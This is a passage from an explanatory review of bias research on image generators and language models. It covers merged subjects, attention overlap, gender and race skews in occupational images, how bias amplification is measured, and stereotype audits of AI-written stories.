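The image network works on a grid of patches. For each patch, cross-attention calculates a weight for every token in the prompt:

$$A_{ij,n} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij}\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_{ij}\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q* is a vector for the patch in row *i* and column *j*, *k* is a vector for a token, and *d* is the length of these vectors. The weights for a patch add up to 1, and the patch receives information from each token in proportion to that token's weight. A patch with a weight of 0.90 for "hippopotamus" and 0.05 for "woman" will probably become part of a hippopotamus. If both weights are 0.45, the patch receives a mixture of information from the two tokens.

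The weights for one word across all patches form its attention map. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) points out that this process does not guarantee every noun a patch of its own. If no patch gives enough weight to "woman", the picture will show only the hippopotamus. The paper calls this *catastrophic neglect*.

They also describe errors of *attribute binding*, in which the model attaches a property to the wrong noun, such as making a bench yellow when the prompt used "yellow" for something else. The encoder may contribute to these errors. In FLUX-schnell, a newer generator, Kaplan and colleagues found that the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" contained no visible green, so the image network had to combine the colour with the animal. "A woman with a hippopotamus" names no colours, but "woman" implies a face, hair and perhaps clothes. Merging is similar to a binding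 error that attaches these features to the hippopotamus.

*Self-attention* also helps determine whether two nouns produce one body or two, because it relates the patches to one another and so groups them into objects. *CoCoNO* (2024) describes a case where the attention maps for "parrot" and "monkey" fell on the same group of patches, which produced a parrot with a monkey's feet. The same problem can instead leave out one of the animals, as happened with "bear" and "deer", where both maps were strong but there was again only one group of patches.

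Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, compared three possible causes of missing objects: weak attention, attention spread over too wide an area, and overlap between the two nouns' maps. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 190 prompts, each naming two objects. One of their overlap measures, for maps *p* and *q* that each add up to 1, is:

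$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{p_{ij}\,q_{ij}}{p_{ij}+q_{ij}}$$

The overlap score for two objects' attention maps is 0 when the maps share no patches and 0.5 when they are identical. Overlap predicted missing objects better than weak or scattered attention did. To test whether overlap causes objects to go missing, the researchers adjusted the unfinished image during the first 25 of 50 denoising steps to move the centres of the two maps apart. On a larger set of two-object prompts, this raised human ratings of whether the objects were present by 23.3 percentage points.

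That is good evidence that overlap causes missing objects in this model. The evidence on merging is less direct because the raters scored each object as present, partly present or missing and did not count merged bodies separately. Emu is also a diffusion model, so the explanation probably applies to it, but it may not apply to generators that build images piece by piece.

Merging also depends partly on chance, because each picture starts from different random noise. *InitNO* (2024) shows existing methods fusing cat faces with rabbit ears, and one method drew "a dog and a turtle" correctly from only one of the starting points shown. A tester therefore needs many pictures to estimate how often a prompt goes wrong. Epstein and colleagues put the failure rate for their hippopotamus prompt at 25% before fine-tuning, but that includes pictures missing the woman or the hippopotamus as well as merged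 ones.

### How well do current generators handle several subjects?

For simple prompts, the problem of missing objects is nearly solved. GenEval, a widely used test from 2023, includes prompts that name two everyday objects. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had people judge the pictures, and they found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% of all GenEval prompts right, while the test's automatic judge gave it only 82.1%. *EPIC* (2026) rechecked 16 two-object pictures that the automatic judge had rejected and found all 16 correct, although it also used an AI model as the judge.

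Kamath and colleagues then built a harder test with up to three kinds of object per prompt, often in odd combinations such as a green bagel beside a metal flamingo. People checked each part of the prompt separately:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Positions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 30.4% | 11.7% | 17.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74.1% | 42.4% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
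| Flux.1-dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 60.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.2% | 86.7% |

The best models almost always drew the requested objects, even in unlikely combinations. They made more mistakes with attributes, often attaching them to the wrong object, and many more with positions. Because these errors add up, Gemini followed 58% of three-part prompts completely, but only 4% of ten-part prompts.

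People were told to judge whether a picture matched the prompt separately from whether its objects were well formed, so the 99% does not mean that only 1% of pictures merged objects. In one example, a picture of two dogs matched the prompt even though one dog had two faces. By that standard, a body that was recognisably both a cow and a pig might pass. The test's vocabulary also has 20 animals but no people.

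Images with merged subjects can still get good automatic scores. Chefer and colleagues noticed that a car in the shape of a bird could score well on CLIP similarity for both "car" and "bird". Composable Diffusion, an earlier method that often blended subjects, did fairly well on some of these image-based comparisons. But it came last on all three types of prompt when the researchers had software caption the pictures and compared the captions with the prompts.

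*SANEval* (2026) reports that generators still struggle to bind attributes across several objects, and *Composing People Together* (2026) describes continuing trouble with scenes in which people interact. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 very hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Google's Nano Banana Pro satisfied every requirement in 23.9% of the pictures the researchers could score, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 in 14.9%. A woman standing beside a hippopotamus is a much easier request, so these scores are weak evidence of how well generators would handle it.

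The same test suggests that prompt rewriting is one reason commercial products may merge subjects less than their image models would alone. When a language model rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. A rewritten prompt can give each subject its own description and place in the scene. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, "a dog right of a teddy bear" became a paragraph with separate details about the dog's coat and the bear's stitched nose. On spatial prompts, however, GPT-Image-2.5's score fell from 18.4% to 12.5% after rewriting.

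Current generators probably merge women with hippopotamuses much less often than the early version of Emu did, though none of these benchmarks measures that rate. *MultiCompose* (2026) comes closer by measuring whether different subjects keep separate identities, but it covers personalised models, which have learned to draw particular subjects from a user's pictures.

### Rare pairings or a learned link?

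Epstein and colleagues offer two conjectures about why problematic associations occur. First, some pairings, such as women with elephants, may be rare in the training data, which makes a model that follows prompts poorly more likely to merge them. Models that better understand words like "with" and "next to" should do this less often. Second, a model may have already learned a link between a group and a negative concept. In that case, some faults would remain even if the model followed prompts well, and developers would have to fine-tune it on those particular pairings.

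Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, provide indirect evidence for the first conjecture. They measured how unusual a pairing is with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

For example, if "woman" is in 1 of every 50 captions and "hippopotamus" is in 1 of every 100,000, the two would appear together by chance in 1 of every 5 million. If they actually appear together in 1 of every 50 million, the pairing is ten times rarer than expected by chance and its PMI is negative. CLIP recognised an object 14 percentage points less often in the most unusual 5% of pairings than in the least unusual 5%.

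That result concerns recognising objects, not drawing them. Qu and Xie made their test pictures with Flux.1-dev and found them realistic even for rare pairings, although the prompts were full captions written by a language model. The high object scores in *GenEval 2* also suggest that rarity alone does not cause merging in current models, though it remains a plausible explanation for older ones. CLIP, a common component of image generators, gives non-human labels to Black faces more often than to White faces. This suggests that at least one such component can contain the link proposed in the second conjecture.

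The two conjectures make different predictions:

| Test | Rare pairing | Learned link |
|---|---|---|
| Change "woman" to "man" | Similar rates, if both pairings are equally rare | More merging for women |
| Change "hippopotamus" to an equally rare animal that isn't an insult | Similar rates | Less merging |
| Use a model that follows prompts better | Merging mostly disappears | Some merging remains |
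| Prompt only for "a woman" | No animal features | Occasional animal features |

The first test is to swap the group named in the prompt for another, and Epstein and colleagues don't report doing this. They also give no result for "a person and a sheep" to compare with their prompt about an aromantic person. Their results table misspells "aromantic" as "aromatic", and if the model received that spelling, the prompt did not name a group.

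A simple swap could still mislead, because pictures of men with hippopotamuses may be more common than pictures of women with them. A tester can allow for this by adding a second animal. Suppose a model merges 25% of women and 10% of men with hippopotamuses. If it merges 23% of women and 9% of men with giraffes, the gap is nearly the same for an animal that people rarely use to mock women's weight, so the insult explains little of it. If it merges 10% of both with giraffes, the gap is specific to hippopotamuses and a learned link is much more likely. Even the simple comparison between 25% and 10% needs about 100 pictures per prompt for an 80% chance of statistical significance.

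Equal rates for men and women would not prove that rarity was the cause either, because a model that had learned from cartoons to draw hippopotamuses in clothes might merge both men and women with them. Prompting for "a hippopotamus" alone would help identify this, since the clothes should still sometimes appear.

### When the fault affects every group equally

Suppose the swap test finds that a generator merges men and women with hippopotamuses equally often. This is the borderline case under Blumer's account, because the model treats both groups the same but the resulting images insult one group more than the other. One reason not to call it a problematic association is that the name could lead a developer to choose the wrong repair. The developer might fine-tune the model on images of women with hippopotamuses and leave the general fault in place, so it would reappear with another group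 and animal.

The term could also become too broad. Many animals are used as insults in some language, so if every merged picture that could be taken as an insult counted as problematic, nearly all merging would.

The opposing argument is based on how the picture affects the person who sees it. A woman who asks for a picture of herself with a hippopotamus and gets one with her face on its body doesn't see the equally strange pictures of men, so they don't make hers less insulting. Equal error rates can also cause unequal harm. If a generator merged 2% of all people with whatever animal was in the prompt, a Black person merged with a chimpanzee would suffer a far worse insult than a white person merged with a giraffe.

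Both arguments are sound, but the swap test concerns the cause of the picture, while the other argument concerns whether the picture is demeaning. Equal rates are a good reason not to claim that the model has learned a prejudice against women. Whether the picture is demeaning depends on the history of the comparison, which the rates for other groups do not change. It therefore makes sense to count the picture as a problematic association and treat its cause as a general drawing fault. A developer should improve how the model handles all pairings, but could reasonably release a model that merges a few men with giraffes and still hold back one that merges Black people with chimpanzees at a much lower rate.

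## Why do models link groups with occupations and traits, and how strongly?

An image generator can draw every engineer perfectly and still show nearly all of them as men, so better drawing will not remove the link between engineers and men. Researchers broadly agree that such links come mainly from the pictures and captions in the training data, but they dispute whether models repeat these links or make them stronger. The answer depends heavily on which training pictures the model's output is compared with.

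### What the captions contain

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* counts who appears in one widely used training set. Software found and labeled nearly 200 million people in the pictures. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. Only 17% of the pictures with people showed both men and women, so most of their captions are paired with a single gender.

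The researchers then searched for captions containing any of 63 words about crime. Men appeared in the matching pictures 57% more often than their share of the whole collection would predict. Black people appeared 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. The search did not separate suspects from victims, lawyers or police officers, but a model that learns which words accompany which faces can learn to link a group with crime from pictures of any of them.

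These counts predict some of what models do. The researchers compared women's share of the training pictures for more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", with their share of the generated pictures. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between categories in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP, which they tested by comparing words with pictures of men and women, the fit explained 57% to 71%.

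A good fit shows that categories with more women in the data also have more women in the output. The proportions may still differ, because a generator that doubled every imbalance could fit the line just as well. The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few captions paired the categories with people who weren't white. There is also causal evidence that the pairing itself matters. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, found that image generators reproduce a link between two features even when the only change to the training data is how often the features appear together, with each as common as before.

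### Cooking pictures and bias amplification

The best-known case of bias amplification involves a recognition model, not a generator. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs. When the model labelled new photographs, which the researchers assumed had the same mix of people, it labelled only 16% of the cooks as men.

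The paper's abstract reports this change as an increase from 33% to 68%. Those figures are the gap between women's and men's shares, which doubled as women's share rose by 17 percentage points.

Cooking was an extreme example. The average amplification across 212 activities was 5 points, and fewer than half showed any. The average was higher, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the people. "Tuning", for example, went from 88% men to 100%.

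Zhao and colleagues point out that training a model only for accuracy encourages it to favour the majority. Suppose a model has to guess the gender of cooks whose faces are hidden, and 67% of them are women. If it always guesses "woman", it will be right 67% of the time. If it guesses "woman" for a random 67% of the pictures and "man" for the rest, it will be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Always guessing "woman" is more accurate, but it mislabels every man whose face is hidden.

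Their measure of amplification ignores how common men are in the whole dataset, a flaw that Wang and Russakovsky later demonstrated using ovens in the COCO dataset. The flaw affects some of the averages more than it affects the cooking example, where the model's labels clearly differed from the proportions in the training data.

A generator has no such reason to favour the majority. It is trained to produce the full range of pictures that go with a caption, so if a quarter of the engineers in the data are women, a quarter of the generated ones should be too. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines why this did not seem to happen.

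### Captions mention gender when it is unexpected

Seshadri and colleagues studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the occupation. If women are *G*% of the generated pictures and *T*% of the training pictures, their measure of amplification is:

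$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

For engineers, *G* was 10 and *T* was 25, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong evidence that the model exaggerates.

However, the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. Caption writers are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but 30% of the male ones. A prompt for "a mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that don't mention gender, which mostly accompany images of men.

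The figures for engineers show how large this effect can be. Women were 40% of the engineers in captions with gender words and 10% in captions without them. Since the overall share was 25%, about half of the captions must have been of each kind. Out of every 100 engineers, then:

| Training captions for 100 engineers | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gender words | 20 | 30 | 40% |
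| Without gender words | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| All | 25 | 75 | 25% |

The model drew women in 10% of its pictures of engineers, the same as their share in captions worded like the prompt, so by this comparison there was no amplification.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations with captions that increasingly resembled the prompts:

| What they compared | Average amplification (points) |
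|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| The original captions, used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Choosing similar captions also corrects for words with several meanings. Captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or a local association, but the model usually drew a national leader. Comparing its pictures with everyone captioned "president" would have mixed different jobs.

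This is convincing evidence that much of the apparent amplification came from the comparison, but with the prompt "A portrait photo of", 8.72 points of amplification remained after both corrections. The last row of the table is also an easy test, because captions that mention a gender specify which gender to draw. When the prompts were captions without gender words, 2.05 points remained. The researchers also excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the output, so their averages omit some of the model's largest departures from its data.

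One could also object to the correction for "president". If the word covers many kinds of leader and the model nearly always draws the kind that has usually been male, that narrowing is part of how the model links men with leadership. Someone who types "a president" sees the same images whatever caused the narrowing.

The explanation matters most when developers try to fix the association. Suppose a developer adds 25 pictures captioned "female engineer" to the 100 pictures of engineers in the example. Women's share of all the training pictures rises from 25% to 40%, but their share of pictures with no gender words in the caption stays at 10%, so the prompt "an engineer" might produce the same pictures as before. Adding pictures of women captioned just "engineer" would be more likely to help.

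### Guidance and later tuning

Guidance, which steers a picture towards the prompt, could add to the link by favouring typical pictures. In an idealised form, guidance of strength *w* changes the probability of a picture *x* for a prompt *c* to:

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\left[\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^w$$

The fraction measures how much more likely the picture is with the prompt than without it. At *w* = 1 guidance has no effect, and higher values favour pictures that are especially characteristic of the prompt.

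Suppose women are 45% of the people in all pictures and 25% of the engineers, and nothing else about the pictures varies. Men then outnumber women by 1.2 to 1 overall and by 3 to 1 among engineers, so prompting for an engineer multiplies the ratio of men to women by 2.5. At *w* = 2 that factor is squared. The ratio becomes 1.2 × 2.5² = 7.5 to 1, and women's share falls from 25% to 12%.

The real effect must be weaker than the formula implies. At a guidance strength of 7.5, a common setting, the formula predicts fewer than one woman per 1,000 engineers, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women 10% of the time. When Seshadri and colleagues used captions as prompts, the pictures matched the captions almost perfectly. Assuming that they left guidance on, this is also evidence against a large effect, but it is weak because detailed captions leave less for guidance to change. The direct test would be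 to run the same vague prompts at several guidance strengths and count the women.

Developers then tune many models towards pictures that people like. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that software used to filter training pictures by quality gives higher scores to pictures of some demographic groups than others. Such a filter could change who appears in the data without anyone deciding to exclude a group.

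A small tuning set could have a similar effect. According to Hammad and Sowah, Meta trained Emu on 1.1 billion captioned pictures and then tuned it on a few thousand attractive ones. In their test, 98% of the chief executives Emu generated were men. If most of the chief executives in the tuning set were men, the tuning may have strengthened the link between men and the job. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the pictures.

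One pair of models shows no sign of such an effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tuned for longer than version 1.4 on higher-quality pictures, yet its amplification was slightly lower by the simplest of the comparisons above, at 12.07 points compared with 12.57. This is only one pair and one kind of tuning, so it doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere. Tuning and filtering remain plausible causes, but nobody has measured their effects separately from those of the rest of a model's training.

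### Audits of models from 2022 to 2024

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues published an influential early audit of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reports that the images generated from prompts for occupations and traits exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities, and that asking for the opposite of the stereotype had limited effect. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

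Gupta and Brown tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved. They generated 8,000 pictures, with each of four versions producing 20 for every combination of 20 occupations and five neutral wordings. Software called DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even in ten historically female occupations, such as nurse and librarian, it labelled 57.6% as men.

The study compares these pictures with figures for 2023 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and some of its printed gaps need correcting:

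- Women were 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 82% of those in the workforce. That is a gap of 60 points, not 62.
- Women were 8% to 20% of the cleaners, depending on the version, compared with 46% in the workforce. The gap is 26 to 38 points, not 26 to 42.
- Women were 1% to 18% of the scientists, compared with 48%, and the printed gap of 30 to 47 points is correct.
- The abstract gives an average gap of 20 to 46 points. Across all 20 occupations it is 20 to 31. The 46 comes from one version's results for the historically female occupations alone.

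The study's own figures also make it possible to separate the historically female occupations from the historically male ones. The last row applies the same calculations to the workforce:

| | Men, all occupations | Average distance from 50% | Women in historically female jobs | Women in historically male jobs | Average shortfall of women against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77% | 28.9 | 40% | 6% | 27 points |
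| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77% | 31.5 | 41% | 4% | 28 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81% | 32.5 | 35% | 3% | 31 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70% | 29.1 | 55% | 5% | 20 points |
| US workforce | 50% | 31.0 | 81% | 20% | 0 |

Gupta and Brown conclude from the distance scores that newer versions are not reliably fairer. The oldest and newest versions have almost the same score, but a generator that copied the workforce exactly would score 31.0, worse than either. The score counts an all-male set of nurses and an all-female set as equally skewed, so it cannot show whether a model resembles the workforce.

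Of the four versions, the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, comes closest to the workforce because it draws more women in the jobs that women usually do. It still draws almost no women in the other jobs. The difference between women's shares in the two kinds of job grew from 34 percentage points in the oldest version, 1.5, to 50 in the newest, compared with 61 in the workforce. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium therefore draws men less often by default than version 1.5 does, but links gender with occupation more strongly.

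Some of these results conflict with other work. Gupta and Brown report that 40% of the nurses drawn by Stable Diffusion XL were men, but Hammad and Sowah found no men among 50 nurses generated with the same model. The difference is far too large to be chance, so it must come from the prompts, the settings or the labelling. One of the researchers checked DeepFace by hand on 50 pictures and agreed with it on 48, but the sample was too small to show much about its accuracy for any particular occupation. The finding that men outnumber women even in historically female jobs is therefore less certain than the finding for programmers and firefighters, whom every version drew as men at least 94% of the time.

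The study also reports that newer versions are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but much of the measured sensitivity may be noise. Its measure of sensitivity, the spread in men's share across the five wordings, rose from 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points. With only 20 pictures per wording, chance alone would produce a spread of nearly 10 points for an occupation that the model draws as male three-quarters of the time.

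*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) covered more companies and a second language. It used English and German prompts for 151 occupations to generate 21,140 pictures with five models: DALL·E 3, FLUX.1-dev, Playground v2.5, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The models' gender skew differed in direction as well as strength. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Playground drew more men than women, DALL·E 3 was about even, and FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men. Across all five models with English prompts, women were 14% of the people in construction and maintenance and 72% of those in healthcare and social services.

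Unlike earlier comparisons with American statistics, this one found no increase in bias relative to the German workforce. This evidence is limited because the researchers compared broad sectors, which can hide opposite errors for, say, doctors and nurses. Their German prompts also include feminine job titles such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant). If the sector averages include those prompts, they count women whom the prompts explicitly requested.

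The ordinary German prompts have the opposite problem, because job titles such as "Buchhalter" (accountant) are grammatically masculine even though they can refer to people of any gender. When the prompts used such titles, Playground and Stable Diffusion produced images of men more than 80% of the time. Since these titles might reasonably be taken as requests for a man, the result mixes stereotypes about the job with the effect of German grammar.

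Switching to German also changed the apparent ethnicity of the people. White faces rose from 68% to 97% of Stable Diffusion's output, perhaps because German captions mostly accompany pictures from German-speaking countries. Only DALL·E 3 produced fewer than half white faces in both languages.

### Evidence on newer generators

The models in these audits date from 2022 to 2024, and companies have since released several generations of image products. Evidence on the newer products comes from smaller tests of occupations and larger tests of other subjects.

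Gupta and Brown added a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five occupations. Men were 80% of the programmers, 70% of the firefighters, 65% of the cleaners, 35% of the nurses and all of the construction workers. These figures average 70%, although the paper prints 68.5%, which is close to men's average share of the workforce in the same occupations, 67%. However, the model drew a larger share of female firefighters and male nurses than the workforce has. Because the samples are small, the figure for each occupation could be off by about 20 points.

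In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) used Midjourney to generate two pictures for each of 67 occupations, one from the job's name and one from a description of the job. Men appeared in 82% of the pictures generated from names and 66% of those generated from descriptions. Thirteen occupations changed from a man to a woman when the prompt used the description, and two changed from a woman to a man. The paper does not state which version of Midjourney produced these pictures.

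This might mean that job titles are more strongly linked with men than descriptions of the work are. But a description can also suggest a different job. The description for "doctor" was "someone who helps people in hospital", which fits a nurse equally well. The test also used only one picture per prompt, so it shows a tendency across occupations but doesn't measure it for any single occupation.

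Balestrio left out occupations and gave two newer products the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women in 93.7% of the pictures, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6%. The labelling software classified about 96% of the people from each model as white.

Small changes in wording greatly changed how often the OpenAI model drew men. It did so 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% for "someone". With 400 pictures per prompt, this difference is too large to be due to chance. Auditors who tested only one of these prompts would have disagreed with auditors who tested only the other about whether the model mostly draws men.

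The broadest recent audit, by Alvero and colleagues, tested whether 27 image generators depict some groups as more attractive than others. The generators included GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. The prompts named a racial, ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation, but never mentioned looks. The researchers then scored the faces with software trained on people's ratings of attractiveness. For every generator, both of the main scoring programs gave White faces higher average scores than Black and Nigerian faces.

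The software may itself score White faces higher, so the researchers also ran it on photographs of real people. One program scored White faces 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces in the photographs and 0.61 above them in the generated pictures. For the other program, the gap was 0.38 in the photographs and 0.74 in the generated pictures. A constant bias in the software would have produced equal gaps, so the generators must have contributed to the larger ones. Most of the gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for age, skin lightness, hair, makeup and other measurable features.

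The researchers used a third program only as a check. It found much smaller differences, which disappeared after the adjustment. They discount that result because the program supplied both the attractiveness score and many of the features they adjusted for.

This is the strongest evidence that recent products still link race with a trait. It also fits the definition of a problematic association better than many occupational skews do, because the idea that darker skin is less beautiful has a long and well-documented history. However, it isn't evidence of bias amplification, because the photographs came from research collections, not the generators' training data.

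The evidence is mixed on whether newer image generators make people look more attractive than older ones do. The attractiveness gap between generated faces and photographs shrank from Midjourney v6 to v8 when measured by software, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale when rated by people. An auditor who relied only on software would have concluded that the problem had lessened.

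### One engineer, four reference shares

Stable Diffusion drew 10% of its engineers as women. Whether that is too few depends on the reference share:

| Reference share | Women | Difference for a model that draws 10% | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | −40 points | Whether the pictures favour one gender |
| US workforce | 16% | −6 points | Whether they misrepresent who does the job now |
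| All training captions for engineers | 25% | −15 points | Whether the model shows fewer women than its data |
| Training captions without gender words | 10% | 0 | Whether it reproduces what it saw with similar wording |

The same pictures can show a large bias, a small one or none, depending on how bias is measured. The training data contained a higher share of female engineers than the American workforce does, so a shortage of women in the data does not explain the model's output for engineers.

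For some occupations, even the direction of the bias depends on the standard of comparison. The three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew 12% to 20% of pilots as women, far below an equal split but above the 9% in the US workforce. DALL·E 3 drew 73% of pilots as women, above both standards, because Hammad and Sowah were also measuring the effect of OpenAI's rewriting of their prompts.

The choice of baseline should depend on the question. A developer looking for the cause of a skew needs the training captions. A publisher that wants its careers leaflet to encourage girls has good reason to prefer an equal split. A publisher illustrating a report on today's labour market needs workforce figures for the right country and year. Only comparisons with the training data measure bias amplification in the strict sense. Studies often use the term when they compare a model with the workforce, but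 a gap there could come entirely from the training data.

None of these four shares adjusts for a model's general tendency to draw men or women, which the formal measure of association is meant to remove. In Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures, women were 23% of people across all 20 occupations and 22% of social workers, so the model drew social workers as men about as often as it drew people in general as men. The social worker figure alone would suggest a strong link between men and social work, because it is 60 percentage points below women's share of the social work workforce. A developer who corrected only the pictures of social workers would leave the general tendency to draw men in place.

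## How are problematic associations found, and who judges them harmful?

Audits of occupations measure associations that researchers already suspected, such as the one between engineers and men. Finding others requires a search that doesn't start with a list of stereotypes, and someone then has to decide which results are harmful.

### Known stereotypes and open-ended searches

Researchers build most bias tests for language models by listing known stereotypes and turning each one into a multiple-choice question or a sentence with a gap. These tests are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare models, but they can't find a stereotype that their designers left out. A model may also recognise a stereotype in a question and still use it in a story. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) point out in *StereoTales* that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used question-answering test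 of social bias, leaving almost no room for improvement.

In one study, 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as being Jewish, and one situation, such as going to a job interview, and left the rest to the model. Combining 79 facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated by hand for each of ten languages.

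The prompt also asked for many details about the character's background, such as age, ethnicity, religion, politics and housing. This makes the stories easier to analyse, but it pushes models to assign traits that they might leave out of an ordinary story. The results are therefore better evidence of which traits models combine than of how often users see those combinations.

Three small language models then labelled the character in each story on 19 attributes, and the majority label was recorded. If there was no majority, or the story gave no clear evidence, the entry was "unknown". The researchers checked this step by hand on 30 stories in English and French. On average, the recorded labels differed from theirs on 4.8% of the entries and missed a further 8.7%. Gender was correct in all 30 stories, but immigration status was wrong in four. With only 30 stories, the true error rate could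 be as high as about 10% even for an attribute with a perfect score. The researchers did not check the other eight languages.

The next step was to build a table for each pair of attributes, with the facts from the prompts as rows and the traits from the stories as columns. If a table as a whole showed a substantial link, the researchers looked for the individual pairs behind it. They measured each pair by its *lift*:

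$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

For example, if 10% of all characters work in finance but 30% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. Lift resembles the group-to-concept measure of association but divides the two rates instead of subtracting them. The researchers kept pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

That threshold misses associations with very common traits, because lift can't exceed 1/*P*(*b*). If more than half of all characters have a trait, its lift can't reach 2, however strongly a model links it with one group. Low income may be such a trait, since 78% of the Christian characters in the English stories had it. Low income isn't the trait the model added in any of the 50 associations that people later rated most harmful. A model could therefore pass this test even if it made nearly all characters poor and one group the poorest.

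### What the stories contained

The search found 1,580 different associations. Most were harmless, such as associating children with being students. Each model produced around 200 harmless associations and between 20 and 45 harmful ones, with the fewest harmful ones from MiniMax M2.5 and the most from Gemini 3 Flash. Between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests a common source such as similar training data.

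Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that users prefer in head-to-head comparisons tended to produce slightly more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). This may be because models that write better include more details, which gives the software more traits to find, but the study did not test this.

To decide which associations were harmful, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated 50 pairs on two questions: whether the association reinforces a harmful stereotype, from 1 to 5, and whether the pattern is common in real life. About eight people rated each pair, and the researchers called it harmful if the median was at least 4. These are some of the results:

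| Fact in the prompt | Trait the models added | Mean harm rating | Common in reality, according to the raters | Models (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in agriculture | Illiterate | 4.62 | Yes | 5 |
| Lives in a city | Childless | 4.29 | Yes | 5 |
| Christian | Basic education | 4.17 | Yes | 12 |
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 3.88 | Yes | 23 |
| Woman | Administrative work | 3.88 | Yes | 3 |
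| Jewish | Business, finance or law | 3.86 | No | 9 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 3.71 | No | 12 |
| Child | Homeless | 1.57 | No | 5 |
| Child | Student | 1.12 | Yes | 23 |

The raters often considered a pattern both common and harmful, so they did not excuse a pattern for being accurate. They also seem to have distinguished stereotypes from stories that are merely sad. A homeless child is a distressing character, but few people believe that children are typically homeless.

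It is harder to explain why childless city dwellers scored higher than Jewish financiers, an association with a long antisemitic history. Noise is part of the answer, since ratings of the same pair had a standard deviation of about 1. An average of eight ratings therefore has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points. This makes the order of pairs in the table unreliable, and some pairs probably crossed the threshold by chance.

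The raters also saw only the pair, without the stories or any history. A historian could easily name a long-standing negative narrative behind the Jewish financier but would struggle to find one behind the city dweller. A panel is a good way to sort 1,580 candidates quickly, but the ones it selects still need that second check.

### Models as judges of their own stories

The same 23 models answered the same two questions. Their average harm ratings broadly agreed with the human ratings (correlation 0.62), though the models gave the top score about a third as often as people did.

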